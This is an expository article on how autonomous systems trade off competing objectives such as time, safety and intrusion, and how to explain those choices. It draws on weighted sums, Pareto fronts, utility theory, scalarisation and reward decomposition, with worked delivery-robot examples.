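# Explaining choices made under several competing objectives in autonomous systems

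## Choices with several objectives and what it means to explain them

A delivery robot that carries packages through an office building has to choose a route. The person waiting for a package wants it soon, which favors the shortest route, but that route may run past boxes and chairs that the robot could hit, or through private offices where it would disturb people at their desks. The robot is an autonomous system, one that makes decisions itself in response to its inputs, and this decision involves several objectives (also called "criteria" in decision analysis), which are things the system tries to increase or reduce. If one route were best on every objective, there would be little to explain. Often no route is, so the robot has to give something up, and people may want to know why it gave up that and not something else.

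Problems like this are common. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a reservoir whose operators want to generate electricity, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. They also mention an analysis of tank purchases with about seventeen objectives. The delivery robot example is small enough to follow in detail, and Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed an explanation method and tested it on this kind of robot.

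### Objectives, weights and the overall score

Before a robot can trade one objective against another, someone has to decide how to measure them. Sukkerd and colleagues measure travel time in minutes and safety as the expected number of collisions, which depends on the density of obstacles along the path and whether the robot drives at full speed. Intrusion is harder to measure because it has no standard unit. They classify areas of the building as public, semi-private or private and assign a penalty to each degree of intrusion. They point out that a sum of these penalties has no clear meaning for the person who hears it, so their robot instead reports the number of locations at each degree, such as five where it is non-intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive.

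The system then has to combine these measurements. Scalarisation means turning several objectives into one score for each option, so that the system can choose the option with the highest score. The usual method is a weighted sum. The system multiplies the measurement for each objective by a weight, which sets how much one unit of that objective counts, and adds up the products. In the version that Hayes and colleagues define, the weights are positive and sum to 1.

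In an invented example, a robot scores each route from 0 to 10 on time, safety and non-intrusion. Higher is better, so a 10 for time means the route is very quick, and a 10 for non-intrusion means it disturbs nobody. The robot makes one delivery in each of two buildings, and each building has two possible routes.

| Building | Route | Time (weight 0.4) | Safety (weight 0.4) | Non-intrusion (weight 0.2) | Robot's pick |
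|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 6 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| First | B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | |
| Second | C | 10 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| Second | D | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | |

The rule behind the picks is:

overall score = 0.4 × time + 0.4 × safety + 0.2 × non-intrusion

Under this rule, one extra point for time makes up for the loss of one point for safety or two points for non-intrusion. The weights specify only these trade-offs, which depend on the scales. If the designers changed the time scale so that a point stood for two minutes instead of one, the same weight of 0.4 would make each minute count half as much. Sukkerd and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment by stating priorities as prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time.

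Some comparisons do not need weights. Route A beats route B on time, safety and non-intrusion, so nobody who values all three has a reason to take B. B is a dominated option, which means that another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. No set of positive weights could make B win. Route C is much faster than route D, but D is safer and less intrusive, so neither dominates the other. As the building has no further routes, both are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available option dominates them. The set of all Pareto-optimal options is the Pareto front. The weights determine which option on the front the robot chooses, and a robot with a heavy enough weight on safety would have taken D.

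Using a weighted sum also involves an assumption about what people want, which can be false. Suppose the recipient needs the package for a meeting at ten. A two-minute delay doesn't matter at nine o'clock but matters a great deal at one minute to ten, so no fixed weight per minute can describe the recipient's preference. Hayes and colleagues warn that many standard learning methods cannot use a non-linear preference like this, because the methods rely on rewards that add up from step to step.

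### One choice and a whole policy

A robot usually chooses its route one junction at a time, without being certain what will happen next. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has four main parts: the states the system can be in (the robot is by the lift, at half speed), the actions open to it (drive to the next corridor, switch to full speed), the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and the costs or rewards that arise along the way. In a multi-objective MDP, each cost or reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, instead of a single number. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the system takes in each situation.

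To work out what a policy will cost on one objective, say collisions, the robot's planner starts from the following relation, in which *a* is the action that the policy prescribes in state *s*:

J(s) = q(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)

The expected number of collisions from state s to the goal, J(s), is the number expected on the next step, q(s, a), plus the number expected from each possible next state s′, weighted by the probability P of arriving there. Sukkerd and colleagues compute such a total separately for each objective. Because their combined cost is a weighted sum, the planner gets the same result whether it applies the weights at every step or only to the totals for the trip. A single row of the table can therefore represent a trip with dozens of small decisions.

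"Why did it do that?" can mean several different things. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers on systems that learn from rewards by what they explain: a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the policy. Other surveys distinguish local explanations, which cover one choice of action, from global ones, which describe the policy as a whole. Someone who sees a robot turn left at the photocopier may want to know about that turn. Sukkerd and colleagues explain the entire plan because, they argue, the trade-off between objectives lies in its long-term consequences, which people find hard to work out from individual moves. The left turn may take extra time and look pointless to someone who doesn't know that it avoids a row of private offices two corridors later.

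The choice between C and D falls between these levels because it is a single decision between two complete plans. An explanation of it can be correct and still leave the user unable to predict what the robot will do in a third building. To predict that, the user would need to know the rule, including the weights.

### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, judge explanations by what the recipient will do with them. They distinguish questions about why a system reached an outcome, why it did not reach another, and how to change the system so that it does better, and different people ask the delivery robot different questions.

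A user mostly wants to know whether the robot shares their priorities. In Sukkerd and colleagues' scenario, the user has a definite ranking of time, safety and intrusion but does not know whether the robot's objective function matches it. The robot presents its plan, and the user has to judge whether it is the best one available by their own priorities. Sukkerd and colleagues regard some mismatch as inevitable, since people's preferences change over time and methods for learning them are limited. A user who cares most about safety cannot detect the mismatch from hearing only that route C takes little time, but knowing that D exists would help.

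An engineer wants to know which part of the system is at fault. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. It could have swerved, and it estimated that swerving would nearly eliminate the risk to the vase but raise the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percent. The robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, in which case its estimate for that objective needs correcting. If the estimate is right but a 0.5 percent chance of a harmless bump was worth accepting to save the vase, the weights need correcting instead. The engineer can't tell from the broken vase alone which of the two is wrong.

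After an accident, people who had no part in designing or using the robot may also want its choices explained. In October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light and collided with a bus. The driver braked sharply and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The robot's maker, Starship Technologies, opened an internal investigation and promised to share the result with the police and the public. The bus's insurer also has an interest, because it may recover what it pays the victims from the robot's owner if the robot or its operator caused the accident, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. Starship initially said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and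 that a light sensor had not worked properly, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. If so, the fault was in perception. A robot that weights its objectives correctly can still drive into traffic if it mistakes red for green, because the safety score in its weighted sum is wrong. The company added that the absence of vehicles approaching the robot may also have influenced the decision to cross, and an investigator would want to know how much.

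To answer that, the robot has to keep the right records. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on transparency from the engineering association IEEE, with separate requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, one level requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" For investigators, a lower level requires a log of the robot's high-level decisions, and a higher one requires the reasons as well. In the invented example, the lower level would yield the entry "took route C", while the higher one would presumably have to include the scores and the weights. The draft also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the choice, and an investigator has little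 use for one that doesn't, however sensible it sounds. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* used the finished version, IEEE Standard 7001-2021, as the guideline for a robot in an experiment on human-robot interaction.

### Preference order, preference strength and degree of conflict

Suppose the robot reports that it preferred C to D. This gives the preference order (which option ranked higher) but not the preference strength (how much more the robot preferred C). For a system that uses a weighted sum, the obvious measure of strength is the margin, which is the difference in overall score between the chosen option and another one.

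People have long disputed whether such differences mean anything. Economists in the 1930s wanted to work with orderings alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, while Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised formal ways to represent magnitudes. If only the order matters, squaring every overall score loses nothing, although it changes all the margins. Dyer and Sarin (1979) gave the magnitudes meaning by asking people to compare differences, such as whether the step from one alternative to another is larger than the step between two others. They call a function that reproduces the answers a measurable value function.

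This matters for the robot because its scores already presuppose an answer. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) includes a dialogue in which Dyer maintains that anyone who scores each objective separately, without explicit trade-offs against another objective, is implicitly assuming judgements about strength of preference. Smith objects that people do this all the time without mentioning such judgements, and Dyer agrees that they do. A designer who scores time from 0 to 10 without considering trade-offs against safety implicitly assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 9 to 10. If that is untrue for the person waiting for the package, the margin misstates how strongly that person would prefer the route.

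The degree of conflict in a choice is how much weighted reason there is on both sides, which neither the order of the options nor the margin between them conveys. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) defines this precisely in a model of how people judge automated decisions. For any two options, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each one separately. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake, and their difference measures how decisive the comparison is. If the sum falls below a threshold, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the sum is large but the difference is small in proportion to it, the person is in conflict, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. A forced choice between the two options would record indifference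 and conflict in the same way.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, prove a related result for statistical models, that a prediction's non-zero net score (support minus opposition) does not determine how much the evidence for and against it conflicts. They define conflict as twice the smaller of support and opposition, divided by their sum, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Support of 1 and opposition of 0 give a net score of 1 and a conflict of 0. Support of 10 and opposition of 9 give the same net score but a conflict of 18/19, or about 0.95. In general, a non-zero net score is compatible with any total amount of evidence at least as large as its magnitude. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that their proof does not establish that high-conflict predictions are more often wrong.

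The ratio between support and opposition has a drawback as a measure for choices, because it ignores their absolute amounts. Support of 0.01 against opposition of 0.01 gives nearly 1, the same as 10 against 10, although the tiny amounts clearly indicate indifference. Flanigan and Si's model uses a threshold to take the absolute amounts into account.

When Flanigan and Si write about conflict, they are describing people, who may be unable to settle on an answer, and they do not assume that a person really prefers the option with the highest weighted total. The delivery robot has fixed weights and settles everything except an exact tie by arithmetic, so a high degree of conflict describes its options and weights and does not imply that it hesitated.

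### Five views of what to convey

Researchers disagree about which of these facts an explanation should contain. Some consider the overall score enough because it already weighs every objective appropriately. Others would split the score into each objective's contribution, so that people can see the reasons for and against the choice. Advocates of contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this rather than that?", would describe the routes the robot rejected and what each would have gained and lost. Others want the system to report how strongly the objectives conflict, so that people do not mistake a close call between strong opposing reasons for a clear case or a matter of indifference. Some would instead show people the range of possible compromises and let them choose.

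## The case for one overall score, and what the score hides

A robot that maximises an overall score can explain in one line why it chose route C, by reporting that C scored 6.0 and D scored 5.5. A single score also makes any two routes comparable, which helps when a building has two hundred routes and reading three figures for each would be tedious. The explanation is faithful too, because a system that always picks the highest score picked C for exactly that reason. A friendlier explanation that someone writes afterwards may misstate what mattered. Utility theory, the study of when numbers can represent preferences, provides a deeper argument, that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways already chooses as if by one number, even if they never calculate it.

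### The conditions for one number

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what those ways are, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their result to artificial agents. The agent has to compare gambles as well as certain outcomes, because it seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to. Its preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
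- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which one it prefers. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to a coin flip for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

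Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function *u* represents them. The agent then prefers whichever option has the higher utility, and the utility of a gamble is the average over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

u(X with probability p, otherwise Z) = p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(Z)

The theorem allows the agent any number of objectives, and *u* need not be a weighted sum of them. *u* may depend on time, safety and intrusion in a much more complicated way.

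Bowling and colleagues identify a further condition for a robot that collects a reward at every step, because the four above allow the value of a step to depend on everything that came before it. In the simplest case, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an agent with an even chance of two trips must not care which of them starts with an extra minute's delay. The recipient with the ten o'clock meeting does care if one trip would arrive just before ten and the other much earlier. One number can still rank this person's trips, but it can't be a sum of step-by-step rewards unless those rewards also depend on the time.

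Completeness is the condition to watch when explaining choices. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and for the latter they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. A robot at a junction has to do something, even if it only stops, so its choices will look complete even if its designers' preferences are not. If the designers never decided how many minutes a collision is worth, the weights still imply a number, and the resulting score of 6.0 looks the same as one based on careful thought.

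Some ordinary safety rules violate the other conditions. Suppose a robot must take the fastest option that causes at most one expected collision per hundred trips. It has a 20-minute route with no collisions and a 10-minute route with 1.5 per hundred, so it takes the slow one. If each route is mixed half and half with a collision-free 15-minute route, the mixture with the slow route averages 17.5 minutes, and the mixture with the fast route averages 12.5 minutes and 0.75 collisions per hundred. The faster mixture is within the limit, so the robot prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that maximising one quantity under a limit on another does not always fit their account of goals.

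Strict priorities violate continuity. A robot that always prefers the lower risk of collision, and considers time only to break ties, ranks a fast, safe route above a slow, safe one, and the slow, safe one above a fast, risky one. Continuity requires some gamble between the two fast routes to be exactly as good as the slow one. But any chance of the risky route, however small, makes the gamble worse than the slow route, and with no such chance the gamble is better, so no gamble is exactly as good. A robot with hard limits or strict priorities could still print an overall score next to each route, but it would not use that score to choose.

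### "Reward is enough" and the reply

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and two colleagues at the AI company DeepMind make the most ambitious claim for a single number. They hypothesise that intelligence and the abilities that go with it, such as perception, language and social skill, can arise from an agent trying to maximise one reward signal. They distinguish this from the older reward hypothesis, examined by Bowling and colleagues, that one reward can express any goal. But they also maintain that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover.

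Silver and colleagues' best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no other reward. It learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, and to play safe when ahead, although nobody gave it a weight for any of these. They argue that a single goal also gives a better explanation because it accounts for why an ability exists. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs so that it doesn't get eaten. This seems right for AlphaZero. "It raised the chance of winning" fully explains why the program gave up territory for influence, since both are only means to a win.

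The delivery robot is different because speed is not a means to safety, and neither speed nor safety is a means to leaving people undisturbed. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that a game like Go may have one clear objective and that a single reward can account for some abilities, including learning and imitation, but they deny that it can account for all of them. Animals, they argue, have many drives that work on different time scales. An animal needs to respond to pain at once but can leave hunger for hours or days. They add that a weighted sum restricts which solutions an agent can find, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. They also reverse the argument about special cases. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but a method that handles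 single rewards does not necessarily handle lists.

An agent with a list of rewards still has to choose, and if its choices meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a single number can represent them. Bowling and colleagues, who discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, accept that lists of rewards can express strictly more goals than a single reward can. They note that the extra goals all violate at least one of the conditions. The dispute about goals is therefore about whether people should require a machine to meet those conditions. For a hard safety limit, many would probably rather keep the limit and give up the independence condition.

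Vamplew and colleagues' objection about explanation does not depend on whether Silver and colleagues are right about what produces capable behaviour. Even if they are entirely right, the reward may be a poor explanation to give a user. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a system with a single objective can report little more than the state it perceived and the fact that its action maximised reward. Hayes and colleagues' household robot, asked why it didn't swerve away from the vase, would answer that swerving had "a 3.451 reduction in value". That may be exactly why the robot didn't swerve, but the owner can't tell from the number whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or had the wrong priorities.

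Keeping objectives separate also lets a system recognise a trade-off that nobody has settled. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system tracks these objectives separately, along with its own uncertainty, it can ask a responsible human or shut down. This design deliberately gives up completeness, the ability to rank every pair of options, whereas a fixed weighted sum would select an option even here.

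### The same margin from two different choices

The two buildings show what gets lost even when the score is correct. In the first, A beat B by 6.0 to 5.5. In the second, C beat D by 6.0 to 5.5. To see where each margin came from, multiply the difference on each objective by its weight:

| Objective | A compared with B | C compared with D |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2 | 0.4 × 8 = +3.2 |
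| Safety | 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2 | 0.4 × (−6) = −2.4 |
| Non-intrusion | 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3 |
| Total in favour | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Total against | 0 | 2.7 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing A makes no objective worse. Choosing C gains 3.2 points but loses 2.7, mostly in safety. Someone who sees only the overall scores would think the two decisions were equally clear.

The margin shows how large an error in a single measurement the choice can tolerate. In both buildings, the robot would have to overrate its chosen route's safety by more than 1.25 points before the other route was the better choice. But the margin does not show how the choice depends on the weights. In the first building, A beats B under any positive weights, while in the second, C's lead over D disappears if the weight on time falls from 0.4 to 0.36 and the other two weights grow in proportion to make up the difference.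 A user with slightly different priorities would therefore agree with the robot in the first building but could strongly disagree in the second, and the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

### When a margin measures strength of preference

If the robot reports the margin anyway, whether 0.5 means anything depends on how the designers built the score. In an ordinal utility, which captures only the order of the options, the size of the gap is arbitrary. In a measurable value function, it reflects strength of preference. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, illustrate this with a young doctor who rates five cities for a job: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If her ratings are measurable, she considers moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15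 points).

When a score adds up several objectives, more has to be true. Drawing on *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Sarin's paper of 1979, Smith and Dyer list three conditions that together are sufficient:

- Mutual preferential independence: trade-offs among some objectives do not depend on the levels of the others. How many minutes a user would give up for a safer route must not depend on whether the route passes private offices.
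- Difference consistency: if someone prefers one option to another, then moving up to it from some third, worse option is the bigger improvement.
- Difference independence: an improvement on one objective is equally large whatever the levels of the others. Saving two minutes must be worth as much on a dangerous route as on a safe one. Strictly, this has to hold for only one of the objectives.

A score can rank every option correctly without measuring how strongly one is preferred to another. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, on a scale up to 1, by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order of any two lives, so the sum works as a score for making choices. On that score, raising quality from 0.2 to about 0.45 adds as much as raising it from 0.45 to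 1. But the second improvement is more than twice as large by the person's own valuation, with length and consumption held fixed. Difference independence fails here because better health is worth more to this person the longer they live.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If an analyst asks this person for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally say 0.6. A sum built from such answers may rank lives in the wrong order, which is worse than a misleading margin because it leads to wrong choices.

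Not everyone accepts that strength of preference means anything. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that, if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. No choice a person could make corresponds directly to the answer. One alternative is to measure strength of preference in money. If the doctor would be just as happy with $100,000 in Los Angeles as with $120,000 in Ann Arbor, the difference between the cities is worth $20,000 to her. This figure has a concrete meaning, but the method assumes it would be the same at any salary, and a richer doctor might well pay more to live where she likes.

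Gambles offer another way to compare margins. Bowling and colleagues show that an agent prefers A to B by the same amount as C to D exactly when it is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Both gambles have an average score of 5.75 for the delivery robot, so its two margins are equal by this test if it maximises its expected score. A person's margins might not pass both tests. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* treats preferences over gambles and judgements of strength as two fundamentally different kinds of measurement, and shows that people answer the two differently. Someone may feel that the steps from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 are equally large and still take a certain 5 over a coin flip between 0 and 10, because they dislike risk.

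### Rescaling an objective

The conditions also presuppose a scale for each objective, which designers have some freedom to choose. In the standard form that Smith and Dyer describe, the worst level of each objective gets 0, the best gets 1, and the weights add up to 1. Someone has to decide what "worst" and "best" refer to. Suppose the robot's designers use the worst and best levels among the routes available in the second building, and rescale each objective to run from 0 to 10. C now gets 10 for time and 0 for safety and non-intrusion, while D gets the reverse. With the old weights, C scores 4.0 and D scores 6.0, so the robot takes D. The routes are the same as before, but D's advantage of 1.5 points in non-intrusion now counts as 10.

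To preserve the original trade-offs, the designers would have to shrink each weight by the same factor they used to stretch its scale, which gives 0.32, 0.24 and 0.03. If they then scale the weights up to sum to 1 again, C wins by about 5.42 to 4.58. The robot's priorities are the same as at the start, but its margin has grown from 0.5 to about 0.85. Percentages are no more reliable. C's score is 9 percent higher than D's in the original version, but adding 100 to every score cuts that to less than half a percent without changing any choice. The ratio between two margins on the same scale stays the same when the designers multiply all the overall scores by a positive number or add a constant to them, so a margin twice as large as another remains twice as large.

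Designers of current AI systems make such decisions by hand. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes how search agents, which look up information to answer questions, are trained. The reward adds the answer's accuracy to 0.25 times the agent's progress in finding the right material, with both measured from 0 to 1. With that coefficient, a perfect answer always scores higher than a worthless one, however the search went. But an answer with accuracy 0.4 and a perfect search scores 0.65, while one with accuracy 0.6 and no progress scores only 0.6. Before settling on 0.25, the developers tried several coefficients on 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each one reversed the ranking of two answers that differed in accuracy. A user who sees only the combined reward can't tell that anyone made these decisions.

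Engineers usually choose these weights by trying some, watching what the system does and adjusting them until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind, because the engineers see only the results of the weights they happen to try, and because doubling the reward for electricity, say, need not double the electricity produced. They compare two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly but smoothly. The earlier study used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some control policies that were better than the earlier study's. Hayes and colleagues also think the practice leaves engineers to make a decision that belongs to someone else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir.

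### Compromises that no weights select

Under a weighted sum, some compromises can never win, whatever the weights. Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. None dominates another. If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the overall scores are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme routes always scores 5 or more and beats the compromise. On a graph, the compromise route lies below the straight line between the two extremes, in a concave region of the Pareto front.

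Rejecting the compromise can be reasonable, because a robot that alternates between the extreme routes averages 5 on both objectives, which beats 4 on both. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily commute, where a traveller may want to balance the objectives on average over many journeys or on every single one. For routine parcels, balance on average may be enough. If each delivery has to be tolerably quick and tolerably safe, (4, 4) is the only acceptable route. A user who hears that it "scored lower" might wrongly conclude that different weights would have selected it.

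Chebyshev scalarisation, a different formula, can select the compromise route. It measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies the shortfalls by the weights, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, the extreme routes each have a largest shortfall of 5 and the compromise has one of 3, so the compromise wins. This method still gives each option a single score, so the example counts against weighted sums but leaves open whether another single score would work.

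The Chebyshev formula helped less in practice than it should in theory. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested it and the weighted sum on a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure lies further away, so the submarine trades value against the number of steps. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a concave front. They trained a learning program with eleven different pairs of weights for each formula and averaged the results over ten trials. The program ended up with two of the ten solutions using the weighted sum, both of them extremes, and three using the Chebyshev formula. Pareto Q-learning, a method that learns many trade-offs at once and needs no weights, ended up with nine.

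The geometry explains the weighted sum's result, which a finer grid of weights would not have improved, but it doesn't explain the Chebyshev result. Shah and Jeewa observed that both versions found some solutions during training and then lost them, so part of the failure lies in the learning rather than the formula. In a second problem, with three objectives, 64 combinations of weights and an unknown front, the weighted sum found more solutions than Chebyshev (12 against 9 in their results table, but 14 against 11 in their discussion). That problem was too large for Pareto Q-learning.

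The submarine experiment also gives an unintended example of what a single score can hide. Researchers often grade a set of solutions by its hypervolume, a number that measures how much of the space of possible results the set covers. The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions, but its hypervolume was 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97 percent.

### One verdict over several criteria

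There seems to be no good figure for how often an overall verdict hides disagreement between criteria in robots, but a test of AI judges gives some idea of what such disagreement looks like. Developers increasingly use AI models to decide which of two answers is better, and they usually ask for one overall preference. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare pairs of answers to questions about images, judging one criterion at a time, such as completeness, factual accuracy or clarity. Three annotators judged each case, and the benchmark kept only judgements on which they largely agreed. In 315 of its 425 prompts, one answer won on at least one criterion and the other won on another. These conflicts appeared in 206 of 299 open-ended tasks and in 109 of 126 reasoning tasks, where a thorough answer might lose on conciseness.

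That comes to 74 percent, but this doesn't reflect how often conflicts occur naturally, because Xiong and colleagues wanted difficult cases. They threw out pairs on which three AI judges all agreed about overall quality, and in the last round of filtering they mainly kept pairs with conflicts. The figure does show that such conflicts are easy to collect and that careful annotators can agree on them. In each of the 315 cases, a single label, "the first answer is better", would have hidden a criterion on which the second answer won.

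The AI judges often missed these conflicts even though the instructions named one criterion at a time. The best of the 25 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, got every criterion right for 33 percent of the open-ended prompts and 53 percent of the reasoning prompts. Training on overall preferences did not reliably help. Xiong and colleagues tested three judges trained this way from the same base model. On reasoning tasks where human annotators had chosen different winners on different criteria, the base model also did so 66 percent of the time, and the three judges did so 62, 50 and 22 percent of the time. On open-ended tasks, two of the three improved on the base model.

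## Splitting the score into reasons for and against

Route C beat route D by half a point, 6.0 to 5.5. Compared with D, C gained 3.2 points for time and lost 2.4 for safety and 0.3 for non-intrusion. A robot that has these three numbers can report them instead of just the total without losing accuracy, because they add up exactly to the margin that decided the choice. The listener can then object to a specific part of the decision, such as giving up 2.4 points of safety, instead of only accepting or rejecting the result.

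### Learning a value for each objective

The delivery robot scores complete routes, but many autonomous systems learn by trial and error how good each action is, which is called reinforcement learning. Such a system often estimates a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. It takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) mentions a program for the computer game Dota 2 whose reward added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. A Q-value learned from that sum doesn't show which quantities favoured an action.

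Their remedy, reward decomposition, is to keep the quantities apart during learning. The designer divides the reward into named parts, and the system receives a separate number for each part *i*. It still tries to maximise their sum:

R(s, a) = Σ Rᵢ(s, a)

The Q-value then splits in the same way, and each Qᵢ is the expected future reward of one type only:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

For the delivery robot, the parts would be time, safety and non-intrusion, each already multiplied by its weight.

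All the parts have to describe the same future, which is less simple than it sounds. An earlier method updated each part as if the system would later act to maximise that part alone. Suppose the robot is in the second building, just before routes C and D separate. The time part would assume route C (0.4 × 10 = 4.0), while the other two would assume route D (0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for safety and 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 for non-intrusion). These add up to 8.7, although the better route scores only 6.0. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′, and update every part on the assumption that the system will take it. Each Qᵢ(s, a) moves towards

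rᵢ + γ × Qᵢ(s′, a⁺)

Here rᵢ is the reward of that type just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count less. They proved that each part converges to its correct value under the best policy if the problem is small enough to store every value in a table. Larger problems need neural networks, whose estimates can be wrong.

To explain why the system prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of parts from the other:

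Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)

A positive Δᵢ is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. The list is called a reward difference explanation and is drawn as a bar chart. The bars for C against D point in both directions, while those for A against B, in the first building, all point the same way, so readers can tell the two choices apart.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found the bars useful for checking their own programs. They trained one to land a simulated spacecraft, giving it 100 points for landing safely and taking away 100 for crashing. Like many designers, they also used shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning, for things like approaching the landing pad and keeping the speed down. The program learned to land consistently. But when they looked at a moment close to the landing site, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the shaping rewards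 for speed and distance accounted for its decision to fire the main engine. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly affected this decision or most of the others. Such a program could go wrong wherever a shaping reward and the real goal favour different actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the technique to a broad class of other learning algorithms, also to help designers find out why learning fails.

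The bars cover one action in one state, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined them with summaries of the system's overall behavior in a series of user studies.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A system with ten objectives produces ten bars for every pair of actions, which can be too many to take in. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave people six bars for each of four actions, along with maps of the program's attention, and some struggled with the amount of information. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains only the advantages needed to justify the choice and the disadvantages that made those advantages necessary.

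Suppose the robot chooses route E over route F in a third building, where it has six objectives. The differences, already multiplied by their weights, are:

| Objective | E compared with F |
|---|---|
| Time | +3.0 |
| Battery use | +2.0 |
| Wear on the wheels | +0.5 |
| Safety | −2.5 |
| Non-intrusion | −1.6 |
| Noise | −0.2 |

The calculation starts by adding up the disadvantages, ignoring their signs:

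d = 2.5 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 4.3

The next step is to find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than *d*. Adding the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds *d* always finds it. Time alone gives 3.0, which is too little, but time and battery use together give 5.0, so the set does not include wear on the wheels.

The listener may then ask why time was not enough. To answer, take the smallest advantage out of the set and see what remains:

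v = 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0

The last step is to find the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum is greater than *v*. Safety alone gives 2.5, so the set must also include non-intrusion, which brings the total to 4.1. Together these two outweigh the advantage in time, so E also needed its advantage in battery use. The robot can now report that E is quicker and uses less battery, and that this outweighs its being less safe and more intrusive. It leaves out the wheels and the noise.

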